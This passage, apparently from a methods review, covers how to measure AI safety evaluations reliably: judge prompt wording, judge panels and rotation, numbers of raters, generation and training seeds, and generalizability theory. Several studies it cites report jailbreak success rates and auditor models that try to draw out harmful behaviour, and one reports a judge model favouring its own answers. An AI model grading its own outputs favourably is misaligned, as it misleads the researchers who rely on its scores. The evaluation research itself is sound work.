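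DeepSeek V3's measured failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, but it always ranked last. The mean tau between the rankings was 0.89, or fewer than one reversed pair out of 15 on average, and most of the changes were among models in the middle.

Zhang resampled the requests and found that in 84% of the samples, the 12 prompts did not all rank GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same order. The disagreement is less severe than it sounds, because a sample counts even if only one prompt gives a different order. On the full set, Sonnet had the lower failure rate under nine prompts, GLM-5 did under two, and they tied under one. A researcher who picked a prompt at random would usually find that Sonnet had the lower failure rate, but could not be confident in that order.

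Stricter prompts also affected the models unequally. GPT-4.1's failure rate varied by only 2.1 points across the prompts, but its lead over DeepSeek V3 was 10 points under one prompt and 32 under another. Judges flag more borderline answers under a stricter prompt, and some models give more of those answers. Most of the variation came from copyright requests, whose failure rate varied by 39.6 points, while no other category's varied by more than 5.4. Much of the uncertainty about the middle of the ranking is therefore about what counts as reproducing a protected text, which a clearer definition might settle without more judges.

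In a second analysis, Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models, and the mean tau fell to 0.74. This design changed the model and the wording together, so it can't separate their effects. Neither analysis had human labels, so they can't show which prompt was most accurate. It makes sense to fix the judge and its exact prompt before seeing any results, then rescore the same answers with a few other wordings. If two methods swap ranks, the paper should report their order as unresolved.

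### Judges that keep the order but miss severe failures

Some safety evaluations use a third model, the auditor, in addition to the judge and the target (the model under test). The auditor plays the user and tries to draw out harmful behavior over several turns. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a tool for such evaluations, SimpleAudit, and varied all three models. They ran each combination ten times on eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios. The targets included ordinary models and versions with their tendency to refuse removed.

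Gautam and colleagues measured each factor's influence with partial eta squared, which is the variance due to that factor divided by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance, so the values can add up to more than 1. The values were 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Including models without refusals could have inflated the target's value, much as very bad systems lower a swap rate, but the researchers report similar results within each group of targets.

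They argue that a judge influences scores mostly through how harshly it grades, and that this effect cancels when one target's score is subtracted from another's. The auditor's influence does not cancel in this way, because a stronger auditor draws out failures that a weaker one does not. They did not measure how much of the judge's influence came from harshness, but their comparison of verdicts supports the argument, because the more reliable judges often differed by one grade and seldom disagreed about whether a failure was severe.

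The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, gave a passing or low-severity grade to 44% of the cases that a GPT-5 judge had rated as severe. Judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters did this in about 10% of cases, and GPT-5 did it in 4% when it judged the cases again. If the 44% applied equally to methods A and B, the result would be the third row of the earlier table. A would still be ahead, but a company relying on the scores would believe that A fails on 5.6% of prompts when it fails on 10%. A judge can therefore be adequate for ranking methods but not for deciding whether any of them is safe enough to release.

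### Rotating the judges

Having every judge score every answer multiplies the cost by the number of judges. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes rotating the judges instead. With four judges and 100 prompts, the researcher shuffles the prompts and gives each judge 25, which takes the same number of judge calls as using one judge. In a comparison of methods, the same judge should score every method's answer to a given prompt. Otherwise, a difference in severity between judges can look like a difference between methods.

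Zhu and colleagues explain the benefit with a formula for the variance of a model's average score. With $n$ items, $m$ generations per item, and $K$ judges drawn at random from a panel of $J$ to score every generation, it is

$$\frac{V_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{gen}}}{nm} + \frac{V_{\text{noise}}}{nmK} + \frac{V_{\text{judge}}\,(J-K)}{K\,(J-1)}$$

The $V$ terms are the variances from items, generations, leftover noise and differences in severity between judges. Adding items shrinks the first three but not the last, which disappears only when the whole panel takes part. Rotating the judges is enough, because each scores an equal share and their differences from the panel average cancel.

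In a test on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, five models answered the questions and judged all the answers. With a single judge, the judge's severity accounted for over 94% of the variance in a model's average score. Severity mostly shifts all the models' scores together, so it affects the ranking less than that figure suggests. Gemini 3 Flash scored from 8.02 to 9.88 out of 10 depending on the judge, but its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied only from −0.08 to 0.29. Favoritism was a larger threat to the ranking. Four judges put Gemini 3 Flash ahead of GPT-5.2 by 0.11 to 0.19 points, while GPT-5.2, as judge, put itself ahead by 0.47.

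Zhu and colleagues then repeatedly drew five judge calls per question from their data and compared the resulting order with the order from the full panel and all the answers:

| Use of five judge calls per question | Mean tau | Different model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 0.66 | 51% |
| Random judge for each answer | 0.92 | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 0.94 | 27% |
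| Five judges in rotation on five answers | 0.96 | 20% |

Most of the improvement comes from using more than one judge. Rotation adds a smaller improvement over having all five judges score one answer, and here it requires generating five answers per question. Zhu and colleagues counted only the judge calls. On a second benchmark, of mental health conversations, four of the five judges produced the same order on their own, and every design with several judges nearly always recovered the panel's ranking.

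The comparison shows how well each design recovers the panel's order, not the true order. A bias that all five judges share stays in the panel average. Rotation also reduces one judge's favoritism but does not remove it. If one judge in five favors a method by 10 points and the others are fair, the method still gains 2 points. Adding a weak judge to the rotation for variety can therefore make the comparison worse.

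### More raters per item or more items

Suppose a rating means that one person or model scores both methods' answers to one prompt. With $N$ prompts, $K$ ratings per prompt and $R$ different raters who share the work equally, the variance of the measured gap is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{NK} + \frac{\sigma_F^2}{R}$$

Here $\sigma_I^2$ is the variance of the gap from prompt to prompt, $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance from isolated rating mistakes, and $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance between raters in how much they favor one method. A second rating on the same prompt reduces only the $\sigma_R^2$ term. A new prompt reduces both the $\sigma_I^2$ and $\sigma_R^2$ terms. A new rater reduces the $\sigma_F^2$ term, even if no prompt gets a second rating.

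For raters who flag 5% of harmless answers from both methods, $\sigma_I^2$ is 0.107 and $\sigma_R^2$ is 0.084. Suppose that favoritism also shifts the gap by a typical 2 points from one rater to the next, so that $\sigma_F$ is 0.02. Three ways to spend 600 ratings then compare as follows:

| Design | Standard error of the gap | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, all three raters on each | 2.8 points | 91% |
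| 600 prompts, one rater for all | 2.7 points | 92% |
| 600 prompts, three raters in rotation | 2.1 points | 96% |

The rule is to use several raters but only one per prompt, as long as new prompts are cheap. If a new prompt with its answers costs $c_I$ and a rating costs $c_R$, the best number of ratings per prompt is

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_I}{c_R}\cdot\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_I^2}}$$

When a prompt and a rating cost the same, this gives 0.9, or one rating in practice. If a prompt costs 20 times as much as a rating, as it might when each prompt is a hand-built scenario for an agent, this gives four ratings.

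Studies of human ratings seem to favor adding raters per item over adding items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that adding raters made comparisons more reliable than adding items did, and that 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough with more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and Welty, 2024) found that adding raters often mattered more for numerical ratings too. Common practice is three to five raters per item.

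Both studies treated each rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by using DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. They simulated two systems by resampling the human ratings and randomly changing 30% of the ratings for one system. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant difference between the systems, first tracking who gave each rating and then ignoring that information.

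The best design depended on the score. Measuring accuracy, with each conversation reduced to its most common rating, took 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters on each of 125 conversations. Comparing the full distribution of ratings took only 1,000, with 100 raters on each of 10 conversations. Ignoring which ratings came from the same person made the p-values too low. For accuracy at 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 instead of 0.045. In a dataset of toxic comments, the same people rated batches of 20 comments. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500, but one rater per comment was still best.

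These results are consistent with the rule, which applies to an average of individual scores, such as a failure rate. They concern how well a system reproduces the spread of human opinion, and measuring that takes many raters per item because one rating can't show whether a conversation divides opinion. The simulation made one system worse at random across all conversations, but real alignment methods may differ on only a few kinds of request. A set of ten conversations could include none of those requests, however many people rate it.

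### Judges that make the same mistakes

Averaging over several judges helps less when they tend to be wrong about the same answers. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two judges, $K$ judges count as $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$ independent ones, by the same formula as for prompts made from one template. Suppose three judges from one model family are each wrong on 10% of answers. If their errors were independent, any two would both be wrong on 1% of answers. If any two are both wrong on 7% instead, the correlation is (0.07 − 0.01)/(0.10 × 0.90), or 0.67, so the three judges count as 1.3 independent ones, and a hundred such judges would count as only 1.5.

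Models from one family often share training data and methods, so they are likely to prefer similar styles of answer. But models from different companies may still make correlated errors. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared five models and two human readings on 90 items, each asking whether later research had resolved a scientific question. It used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two human readings agreed at 0.17, while two recent models from different companies agreed at 0.60 and gave identical labels on 67 items. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.20 to 0.71, but no model's agreement with either human reading exceeded 0.26.

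High agreement between models can mean that they are all right or that they share the same mistakes. The human readings agreed too little to show which was true here, and the task was not a safety evaluation. To estimate $\rho$ for a panel of safety judges, a researcher has to count how often the judges are wrong on the same answers, using answers with trustworthy human labels. Until someone has done that, agreement among three judges is only slightly better evidence than one judge's verdict.

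## Deciding how many generations and training runs to use

Even with a perfect judge, chance affects both a model's answers and the training that produced the model. Papers call repetitions of either kind "seeds" because a random seed controls each one. Five generation seeds give five answers per prompt from one trained model, while five training seeds give five trained models. A claim about a method, rather than about one trained model, needs repeated training runs.

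### Several answers to each prompt

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's single answer to a request differs from its usual one. Four open models each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at 0 it always chooses the most likely one. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer had the same label as the majority of all 20 in 92.5% of cases. The majority label matched in 95.1% of cases with three answers and 97.8% with ten.

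These figures mix four temperatures, but most evaluations use only one. At temperature 0, the label of a single answer matched the majority label of five answers 98.7% of the time, and at temperature 1 it matched 90.3% of the time. Labels were least stable on requests where the line between harmful and harmless is vague. For 89% of copyright requests and none of the self-harm requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. Some of the changes came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same answer all five times on 154 prompts, but the judge still gave mixed labels on 9 of them.

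Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, or more at high temperatures. That is sensible if the label of each prompt matters, as when a developer wants a list of the requests a model fails on. Extra answers matter less for estimating a failure rate. A mismatch on 7.5% of prompts shifts the failure rate by much less than 7.5 points, because a single answer is worse than the model's usual one on some prompts and better on others, and these errors largely cancel.

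Majority labels are the wrong way to estimate a failure rate. If a model answers harmfully 30% of the time on each of 20 prompts, sampling one answer per prompt gives six failures on average, which is correct. Taking the majority label from many answers per prompt gives zero failures, because the model usually answers each prompt safely. Researchers who collect several answers per prompt should average the scores instead of taking a vote.

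Extra answers reduce only the noise from sampling. In the running example, the paired difference between methods A and B has a variance of 0.1184 per prompt. Suppose that 0.04 of this comes from sampling and the rest from differences between prompts. With $k$ answers from each method to each of $N$ prompts, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0784 + 0.04/k}{N}}$$

| Design | Standard error of the gap | Chance of the right order |
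|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, one answer each | 3.4 points | 88% |
| 100 prompts, three answers each | 3.0 points | 91% |
| 100 prompts, unlimited answers | 2.8 points | 92% |
| 300 prompts, one answer each | 2.0 points | 98% |

The second and fourth designs use the same number of answers, but new prompts help much more than repeated ones. Repeating prompts makes sense when new ones are scarce or expensive, or when the claim is about a fixed set of prompts.

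Testing at temperature 0 removes most of the sampling noise, but it can change the measured failure rate. Fraser and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0. The evaluation should use the temperature that users will get.

### Current practice

Fraser and colleagues say that, because of the cost, researchers usually run an experiment on how fine-tuning affects safety only once. They encourage reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model would be worth more than single runs of five models.

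In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared three training runs of their method on Qwen2.5-7B with three runs of MAGIC, an earlier method of the same kind. Both methods train a model against a second model that keeps generating new attacks. On adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, attacks succeeded 6.8%, 6.2% and 7.6% of the time against the DACE models, and 19.8%, 21.2% and 18.1% of the time against the MAGIC models. The means are 12.8 points apart, while the standard deviations between runs are 0.7 and 1.6 points, so chance in training can't plausibly explain the gap. On harmless requests from the XSTest benchmark, the two sets of models complied 94.1% and 94.2% of the time, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5 points. Yu, Wen and colleagues treat that difference as noise and claim only that their method preserves compliance.

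The repeated runs cover one of the paper's three base models, the one with the largest gap between the methods. On the same WildJailbreak prompts, with one run each, the methods differ by 2.9 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.1 points on Qwen2.5-14B. The 0.1-point difference is practically a tie, and the 2.9-point difference may be one too.

The measured spread also affects how to interpret the paper's single-run experiments with parts of the method switched off. The attack success rate falls by 2.0 points when a store of old attacks is added to MAGIC, by another 2.8 with a grid of attack types, and by another 8.2 with a reward for covering the grid, which completes the full method. If every version varies between runs as much as MAGIC does, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The last drop is clearly more than noise, but the first two might not be.

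*SHARD* resampled answers instead of retraining. Two of its trained models had win rates of 89.4% and 70.7% against the original models' answers, with standard deviations of 3.9 and 3.1 points. These standard deviations reflect only the sampling of answers to 50 prompts and would be smaller with more prompts.

A single training run is sometimes enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says one seed is enough to measure how much of a helper model's draft text a larger model accepts, because the amount varies little between prompts and many prompts give a precise average. But the guide says one seed is not enough to claim that a change in training raised accuracy by 2 points, because results vary too much between runs.

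### How much training runs differ

Measurements of the spread between training runs come mostly from outside safety, and they vary widely. Three papers each used three seeds for reinforcement learning: *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) on mathematics, *DAGent* (2026) for research agents, and *PRIOR* (2026) for models that use tools to answer questions about images. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) used six seeds to compare training on an answer key written by a language model with training on a reference key.

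| Study | Measure | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | Average over six mathematics benchmarks | 0.4 to 0.6 points |
| *PRIOR* | Accuracy over five benchmarks | 0.2 and 1.1 points |
| *DAGent* | Success rate on single benchmarks | Below 1.6 points |
| Yu, Wen and colleagues | Attack success on WildJailbreak | 0.7 and 1.6 points |
| *Judging Is Not Enumerating* | Share of valid answers | 0.4 and 2.9 points |
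| Fraser and colleagues | Unsafe requests fulfilled, most extreme case | About 4 points |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | Accuracy | About 5 points |

The last two figures are estimates. The five runs in Fraser's most extreme case covered a range of 9 points. Five draws from a bell curve span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so the standard deviation here is about 3.9 points. Random sampling of the answers contributes a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and subtracting its variance leaves a standard deviation of at least 3.3 points between the trained models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* calculates that detecting an effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40. At the usual 80% power, both seed counts imply a standard deviation of roughly 5 points.

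An average over several benchmarks varies less than the score on a single benchmark. In *PRIOR*, the method with a spread of 1.1 points overall had a spread of 3.4 points on one of the five benchmarks. Different properties of the same models can also vary by very different amounts, so the spread of one score is a poor guide to the spread of another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the models always reasoned in Greek, as intended, with all three seeds, but their accuracy varied. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for several ways of fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers to harmful requests, but 8.0 points for refusals of harmless requests on XSTest.

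Differences of this size can reverse a ranking. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new reinforcement learning method with the standard one on competition mathematics. In the main experiment, the new method solved 8.6% of problems at the first attempt and the standard one 7.6%. With two other seeds, the standard method led by 8.4% to 8.3% and by 8.7% to 8.2%. But with every seed, the new method solved a larger share of problems at least once in 256 attempts, by 2.3 to 4.4 percentage points.

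### The ceiling set by the number of runs

Suppose the failure rates of models trained with method A have a standard deviation of 3 points around a long-run rate of 10%, and those of models trained with method B have the same standard deviation around 14%. A standard deviation of 3 points is toward the high end of the measured range. With one run per method, the gap between the two models has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2}$, or 4.2 points. The 4-point gap between the methods' long-run rates is 0.94 times that, so the model from A is actually safer in about 83% of cases.

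No number of prompts can raise the chance of the right order above this. With unlimited prompts, a researcher would know exactly which of the two models is safer, but in 17% of cases it would be the one from B. With fewer prompts the chance is lower still, about 77% with 100 prompts and 81% with 600. For $R$ runs of each method, a true gap $\delta$ and a spread $\sigma_T$ between runs, the ceiling is

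$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma_T\sqrt{2/R}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below $x$. For a gap of 4 points:

| Spread between runs | One run | Three runs | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 3 points | 83% | 95% | 98% |
| 5 points | 71% | 84% | 90% |

Whether one run is enough therefore depends on the gap as well as the spread. With a spread of 1.5 points, a single run of each method would nearly always rank A and B correctly. If the gap were 1 point and the spread the same, it would rank them correctly only 68% of the time.

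A large set of prompts makes a single run more misleading, because ordinary significance tests treat the trained models as fixed and ignore variation between runs. Suppose the researcher tests one model from each method on 2,000 prompts, with a spread of 3 points between runs. The standard error from the prompts is only 0.8 points, and about 82% of such comparisons are significant. One in eight of the significant results puts B ahead. If the two methods were equally safe in the long run, the test would still find a significant difference about 73% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, because the two models would differ even though the methods did not.

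Reporting only the best of several runs makes a method look better than it is. With a spread of 3 points, the best of five models has a failure rate that is, on average, 3.5 points below the method's mean. If a researcher trains five models with a new method and compares the best one with a single run of an older method, the new method can appear better by nearly the gap between A and B even when the two are equally good. Reporting the mean avoids this bias, provided the researcher includes the runs that went badly.

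### Estimating the spread

The usual estimate of the spread is the standard deviation of the failure rates $x_i$ from the $R$ runs around their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}{R-1}}$$

If three models trained with method B fail on 11%, 14% and 17% of prompts, $s$ is $\sqrt{(9+0+9)/2}$, or 3 points. Some of this spread may be sampling noise, which the researcher can measure by sampling new sets of answers from one of the models, as in *SHARD*. If their failure rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the spread between the models themselves is about $\sqrt{3^2-1.5^2}$, or 2.6 points.

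An estimate from three runs is very rough. If the runs follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence intervals for an estimate of 3 points are:

| Runs | Interval for the true spread |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 to 19 points |
| 5 | 1.8 to 8.6 points |
| 10 | 2.1 to 5.5 points |
| 3 runs of each of five methods, combined | 2.1 to 5.3 points |

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* lists the score of every run, so the effect can be seen in real data. The six models trained on the key from a language model gave valid answers 69.4%, 76.4%, 71.1%, 75.4%, 70.0% and 73.3% of the time. The standard deviation of all six scores is 2.9 points, but the standard deviation of just three ranges from 0.9 to 3.9 points, depending on which three are used. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), a study of an older language model, warns that even the five seeds it used may be too few.

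To improve the estimate of the standard deviation with the least compute, a researcher can combine the estimates from several methods, as in the last row of the table, by averaging the squared standard deviations and taking the square root. This assumes that the methods vary by similar amounts, which may be false. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, the models trained on the reference key had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, about an eighth of the other group's.

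Error bars also have to allow for the uncertainty of the estimate. For the three models from B, the standard error of the mean is $3/\sqrt{3}$, or 1.7 points. With only three runs, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side of the mean instead of 1.96, so it spans 6.6% to 21.4%. Many papers instead print the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, here 11% to 17%, which looks much more precise.

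Three runs of each method can be enough for a decision, but they seldom give a statistically significant result. If all three models from A are safer than all three from B, an exact permutation test on the six failure rates gives a p-value of 0.10, the lowest possible with three runs each. With four runs each, the lowest is 0.03. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* added its last three seeds for a similar reason, even though the two groups didn't overlap. A t-test can give a lower p-value with three runs, but it assumes that failure rates follow a bell curve, which three runs can't confirm. With a spread of 3 points, A and B would each need about ten runs to reach 80% power, even with unlimited prompts.

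Using the same training seeds for every method takes no extra compute and may reduce the noise, because two runs with the same seed can share the order of their training examples. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the new method's lead with the smaller of two models was 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on three shared seeds, which varied much less than the separate scores would suggest. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, the lead at the first attempt varied slightly more than it would for unrelated runs. Each result comes from three pairs of runs, so neither is strong evidence, and a researcher shouldn't count on the benefit when choosing the number of runs.

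### Repeating more than the fine-tuning

Repeated fine-tuning runs usually start from the same base model, so they can't show how a method would do on a different one. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) estimated how much variation this misses. They took small base models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different collections of text, with three pretraining seeds for each. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, producing 150 models. The text collection accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. The shares are imprecise, but repeating only the safety training would have missed most of the variation.

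Much of that variation may cancel when two methods start from the same base model, since a base model that is hard to make safe raises both failure rates. The remaining variation comes from some base models suiting one method better than the other. If the claim is about methods in general, a researcher who can train each method five times should therefore consider training A and B once on each of five base models instead of five times on one. The spread of A's lead over B across the five pairs then reflects uncertainty from both the base model and the training seed.

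## Dividing a fixed budget between items, judges and training runs

Adding prompts, judges or training runs can each make a ranking more reliable, but all three draw on the same budget. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioral measurement, can be used to compare designs before running them. It is now common in educational testing, where test designers have to decide how many questions to ask and how many graders to use.

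### A pilot and a projection

The researcher starts with a pilot, called a generalizability study, in which models trained with each method answer every item and every judge scores every answer. This complete design lets the researcher split the variation in scores into variance components, such as the variation due to consistent differences between methods or to judges who favor one method. In a decision study, the researcher then uses these components to project how reliable the ranking would be with other numbers of items, judges and training runs.

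The projected figure is the generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects lasting differences between the methods. With $n_i$ items, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ training runs of each method, it is approximately

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mj}^2}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma_r^2}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_j n_r}}$$

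- $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance of the methods' long-run scores.
- $\sigma_{mi}^2$ is the variance from methods doing better on some items than on others.
- $\sigma_{mj}^2$ is the variance from judges favoring some methods.
- $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between training runs of the same method.
- $\sigma_e^2$ is the leftover noise in single scores.

The formula omits item difficulty, judge severity and any tendency of a judge to be strict on particular items. These raise or lower every method's score together, so they don't affect the ranking, but only if all methods face the same items and judges.

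The pilot also needs at least two training runs for some of the methods. If every method has only one run, the estimate of $\sigma_m^2$ includes the variation between runs, which makes the ranking look more reliable than it is.

The documentation of gt4ireval, an R package, shows the arithmetic for a search example with only systems and topics, using 30 systems and 50 topics from the third TREC. The systems' average scores had a variance of 0.00301. Part of this arose because systems did better on some topics than on others. That variance was 0.01015 on single topics, so it contributes 0.01015/50, or 0.00020, to the variance of the averages. The remaining 0.00281 reflects lasting differences between systems, so the coefficient is 0.00281/0.00301, or 0.93. Doubling the number of topics would halve the 0.00020 and raise the coefficient to 0.97.

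If the researcher cares about the scores themselves and not only the ranking, topic difficulty no longer cancels out. The corresponding figure, the dependability index, was only 0.79 for the same data. Reaching 0.95 would take an estimated 69 topics for the ranking but 259 for the scores.

### From the coefficient to the order

A coefficient of 0.95 sounds like a nearly perfect ranking, but it allows a fair number of reversed pairs. The coefficient is roughly the squared correlation between observed and true scores, and also the correlation to expect between two comparable evaluations. If the true scores and the errors both follow bell curves, the expected Kendall's tau between the observed order and the true one is

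$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{E\rho^2}$$

Leaving out the square root gives the expected tau between two such evaluations, and from that the swap rate:

| Coefficient | Tau with the true order | Pairs in the wrong order | Swap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 15% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 10% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 7% | 10% |
| 0.98 | 0.91 | 5% | 6% |

So the tau of 0.9 that search researchers often ask for requires a coefficient of nearly 0.98. The package includes a conversion that Julián Urbano, Mónica Marrero and Diego Martín derived from real search data in 2013, which gives almost the same tau (0.864) for a coefficient of 0.95. The documentation contains a strong warning to take these conversions "with a grain of salt", which is sensible because real systems often come in clusters of near-identical variants instead of following a bell curve.

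### Topics and assessors in search research

*Test theory for assessing IR test collections* (Bodoff and Li, 2007) proposed using this theory for search. Earlier studies had measured reliability by splitting existing topic sets and counting reversals, which requires results from a finished collection. Bodoff and Li pointed out that test theory can estimate a collection's reliability before anyone builds it and indicate whether to spend money on more topics or more assessors. A follow-up article, *Test theory for evaluating reliability of IR test collections* (2008), found that adding topics improved reliability more than adding assessors, at least where its data were representative.

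That fits Voorhees's finding that disagreement between assessors hardly changes the ranking of search systems, but it is a weaker guide for safety evaluations that rely on a single judge.

Urbano's *Test Collection Reliability* (2016) reports that, on average across more than 45 TREC collections, lasting differences between systems made up 7% of the variance in single scores, topic difficulty 57%, and differences in how well systems suited particular topics 36%. With 50 topics, these averages imply a coefficient of 7/(7 + 36/50), or 0.91. Reaching 0.95 would take about 98 topics.

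Urbano checked such estimates on simulated collections with known true scores. The estimated coefficients tended to be too low, though they were fairly accurate for large collections. A pilot of about 20 topics seemed to be enough to project well to larger sets.

An estimate that is good on average can still be far off in a single pilot. For the 30 systems from the third TREC, the 95% interval around the estimate of 69 topics runs from 37 to 114. If a pilot with only 10 topics had given the same variance components, the interval would run from about 32 to 145. The number of systems matters even more. With 50 topics and the same components but only five systems, the interval would run from 8 to about 225, because five systems give little information about how much systems differ in general. Many papers on alignment methods compare only about five methods, so a coefficient from one such paper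 is close to useless for planning. The error terms are easier to estimate, since hundreds of prompts can give a quite precise estimate of $\sigma_{mi}^2$ even with few methods.

### A coefficient describes one set of methods

The coefficient's main weakness is that, like the swap rate, it depends on which methods the researcher compares. Its numerator is the variance between those methods, so an evaluation with the same items and judges looks more reliable when the methods are very different than when they are similar.

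The TREC-3 collection originally had 40 systems. Leaving out the weakest 10 reduced the systems' share of the variance from 17.6% to 6.8%, while the variance from some systems doing better on particular topics hardly changed. Reaching a coefficient of 0.95 would take 29 topics with all 40 systems, but 69 with the best 30.

The same happens in the running example, where methods A and B are each 2 points from their mean failure rate. The variance between them is $(2^2 + 2^2)/(2 - 1)$, or 8 squared points, where the divisor is the number of methods minus one. The paired difference has a variance of 1,184 squared points per prompt. Each method contributes half of that, or 592, and averaging over 100 prompts reduces it to 5.92 squared points of noise per method. With a perfect judge and no variation between runs, the coefficient is 8/(8 + 5.92), or 0.57.

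Adding a method C that fails on 30% raises the variance between the methods to 112. If the noise stays the same, the coefficient rises to 0.95. But an evaluation with 100 prompts still ranks A and B correctly only 88% of the time.

For a handful of methods it is therefore better to work with each pair separately. To do this and also get an overall tau, Urbano suggests dividing each pair's average difference by its standard error at the planned number of items, then using the normal distribution to convert the result into the probability that the pair's order is wrong. The average of these probabilities over all pairs is the expected share of reversed pairs, $w$, and the expected tau is $1 - 2w$. In the simulations this was more accurate than extrapolating from split halves, with a negligible error at 50 topics or more. Like the bootstrap, though, it treats the observed gaps as the true gaps.

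### Judges in a safety benchmark

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the theory to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four models answered 36 prompts, which left 141 answers after three refusals were dropped. Three judge models then scored each answer as safe or unsafe, using several wordings of the instructions. About 94% of the answers were safe, and the judges disagreed mainly about the rest.

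Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers, 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wording of the instructions, and 20.8% from differences between answers within a hazard category. Wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%.

Messing used these components to project the standard error of 360 possible designs. Compared with one judge and one wording, three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and repeating every call eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Replacing some of the items with more judges would cut it by 9% at no extra cost.

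These results are for an average safety score and don't carry over directly to a ranking. If the same judges score every model with the same instructions, their severity and their reactions to the wording largely cancel when models are compared. Those two components make up 56% of the variance. A judge that favors one model can change the order, but Messing's analysis has no separate term for this, a limitation Messing acknowledges, because it treats each answer as an item regardless of which model wrote it. The 43.8% is therefore a good argument for using several judges to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but using several judges for a ranking has to be justified by direct evidence of favoritism, such as GPT-5.2 putting itself well ahead in the experiment of Zhu and colleagues.

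The best use of a budget also depends on the task. MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, needs no judge. Messing found that differences between its questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so adding questions helped most. Using the same budget to ask each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the design chosen using the projection. Researchers therefore need a pilot before applying one benchmark's budget split to another.

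### What an agent leaderboard ranks

A researcher also has to decide which variation counts as signal. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. It analyses the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of results from 29,923 task attempts on nine benchmarks. Each agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions.

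Someone choosing a finished agent wants to rank combinations of model and scaffold, so any advantage from the scaffold counts towards the ranking. The coefficients for this purpose were between 0.935 and 0.994. Someone who wants to know which model is best has to treat a model's fit with a particular scaffold as noise, and the coefficients for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841.

More tasks would hardly help with the models. The formula for their coefficient has the same form as the one above, with scaffolds in place of judges, and as the number of tasks grows it approaches

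$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{ms}^2/n_s}$$

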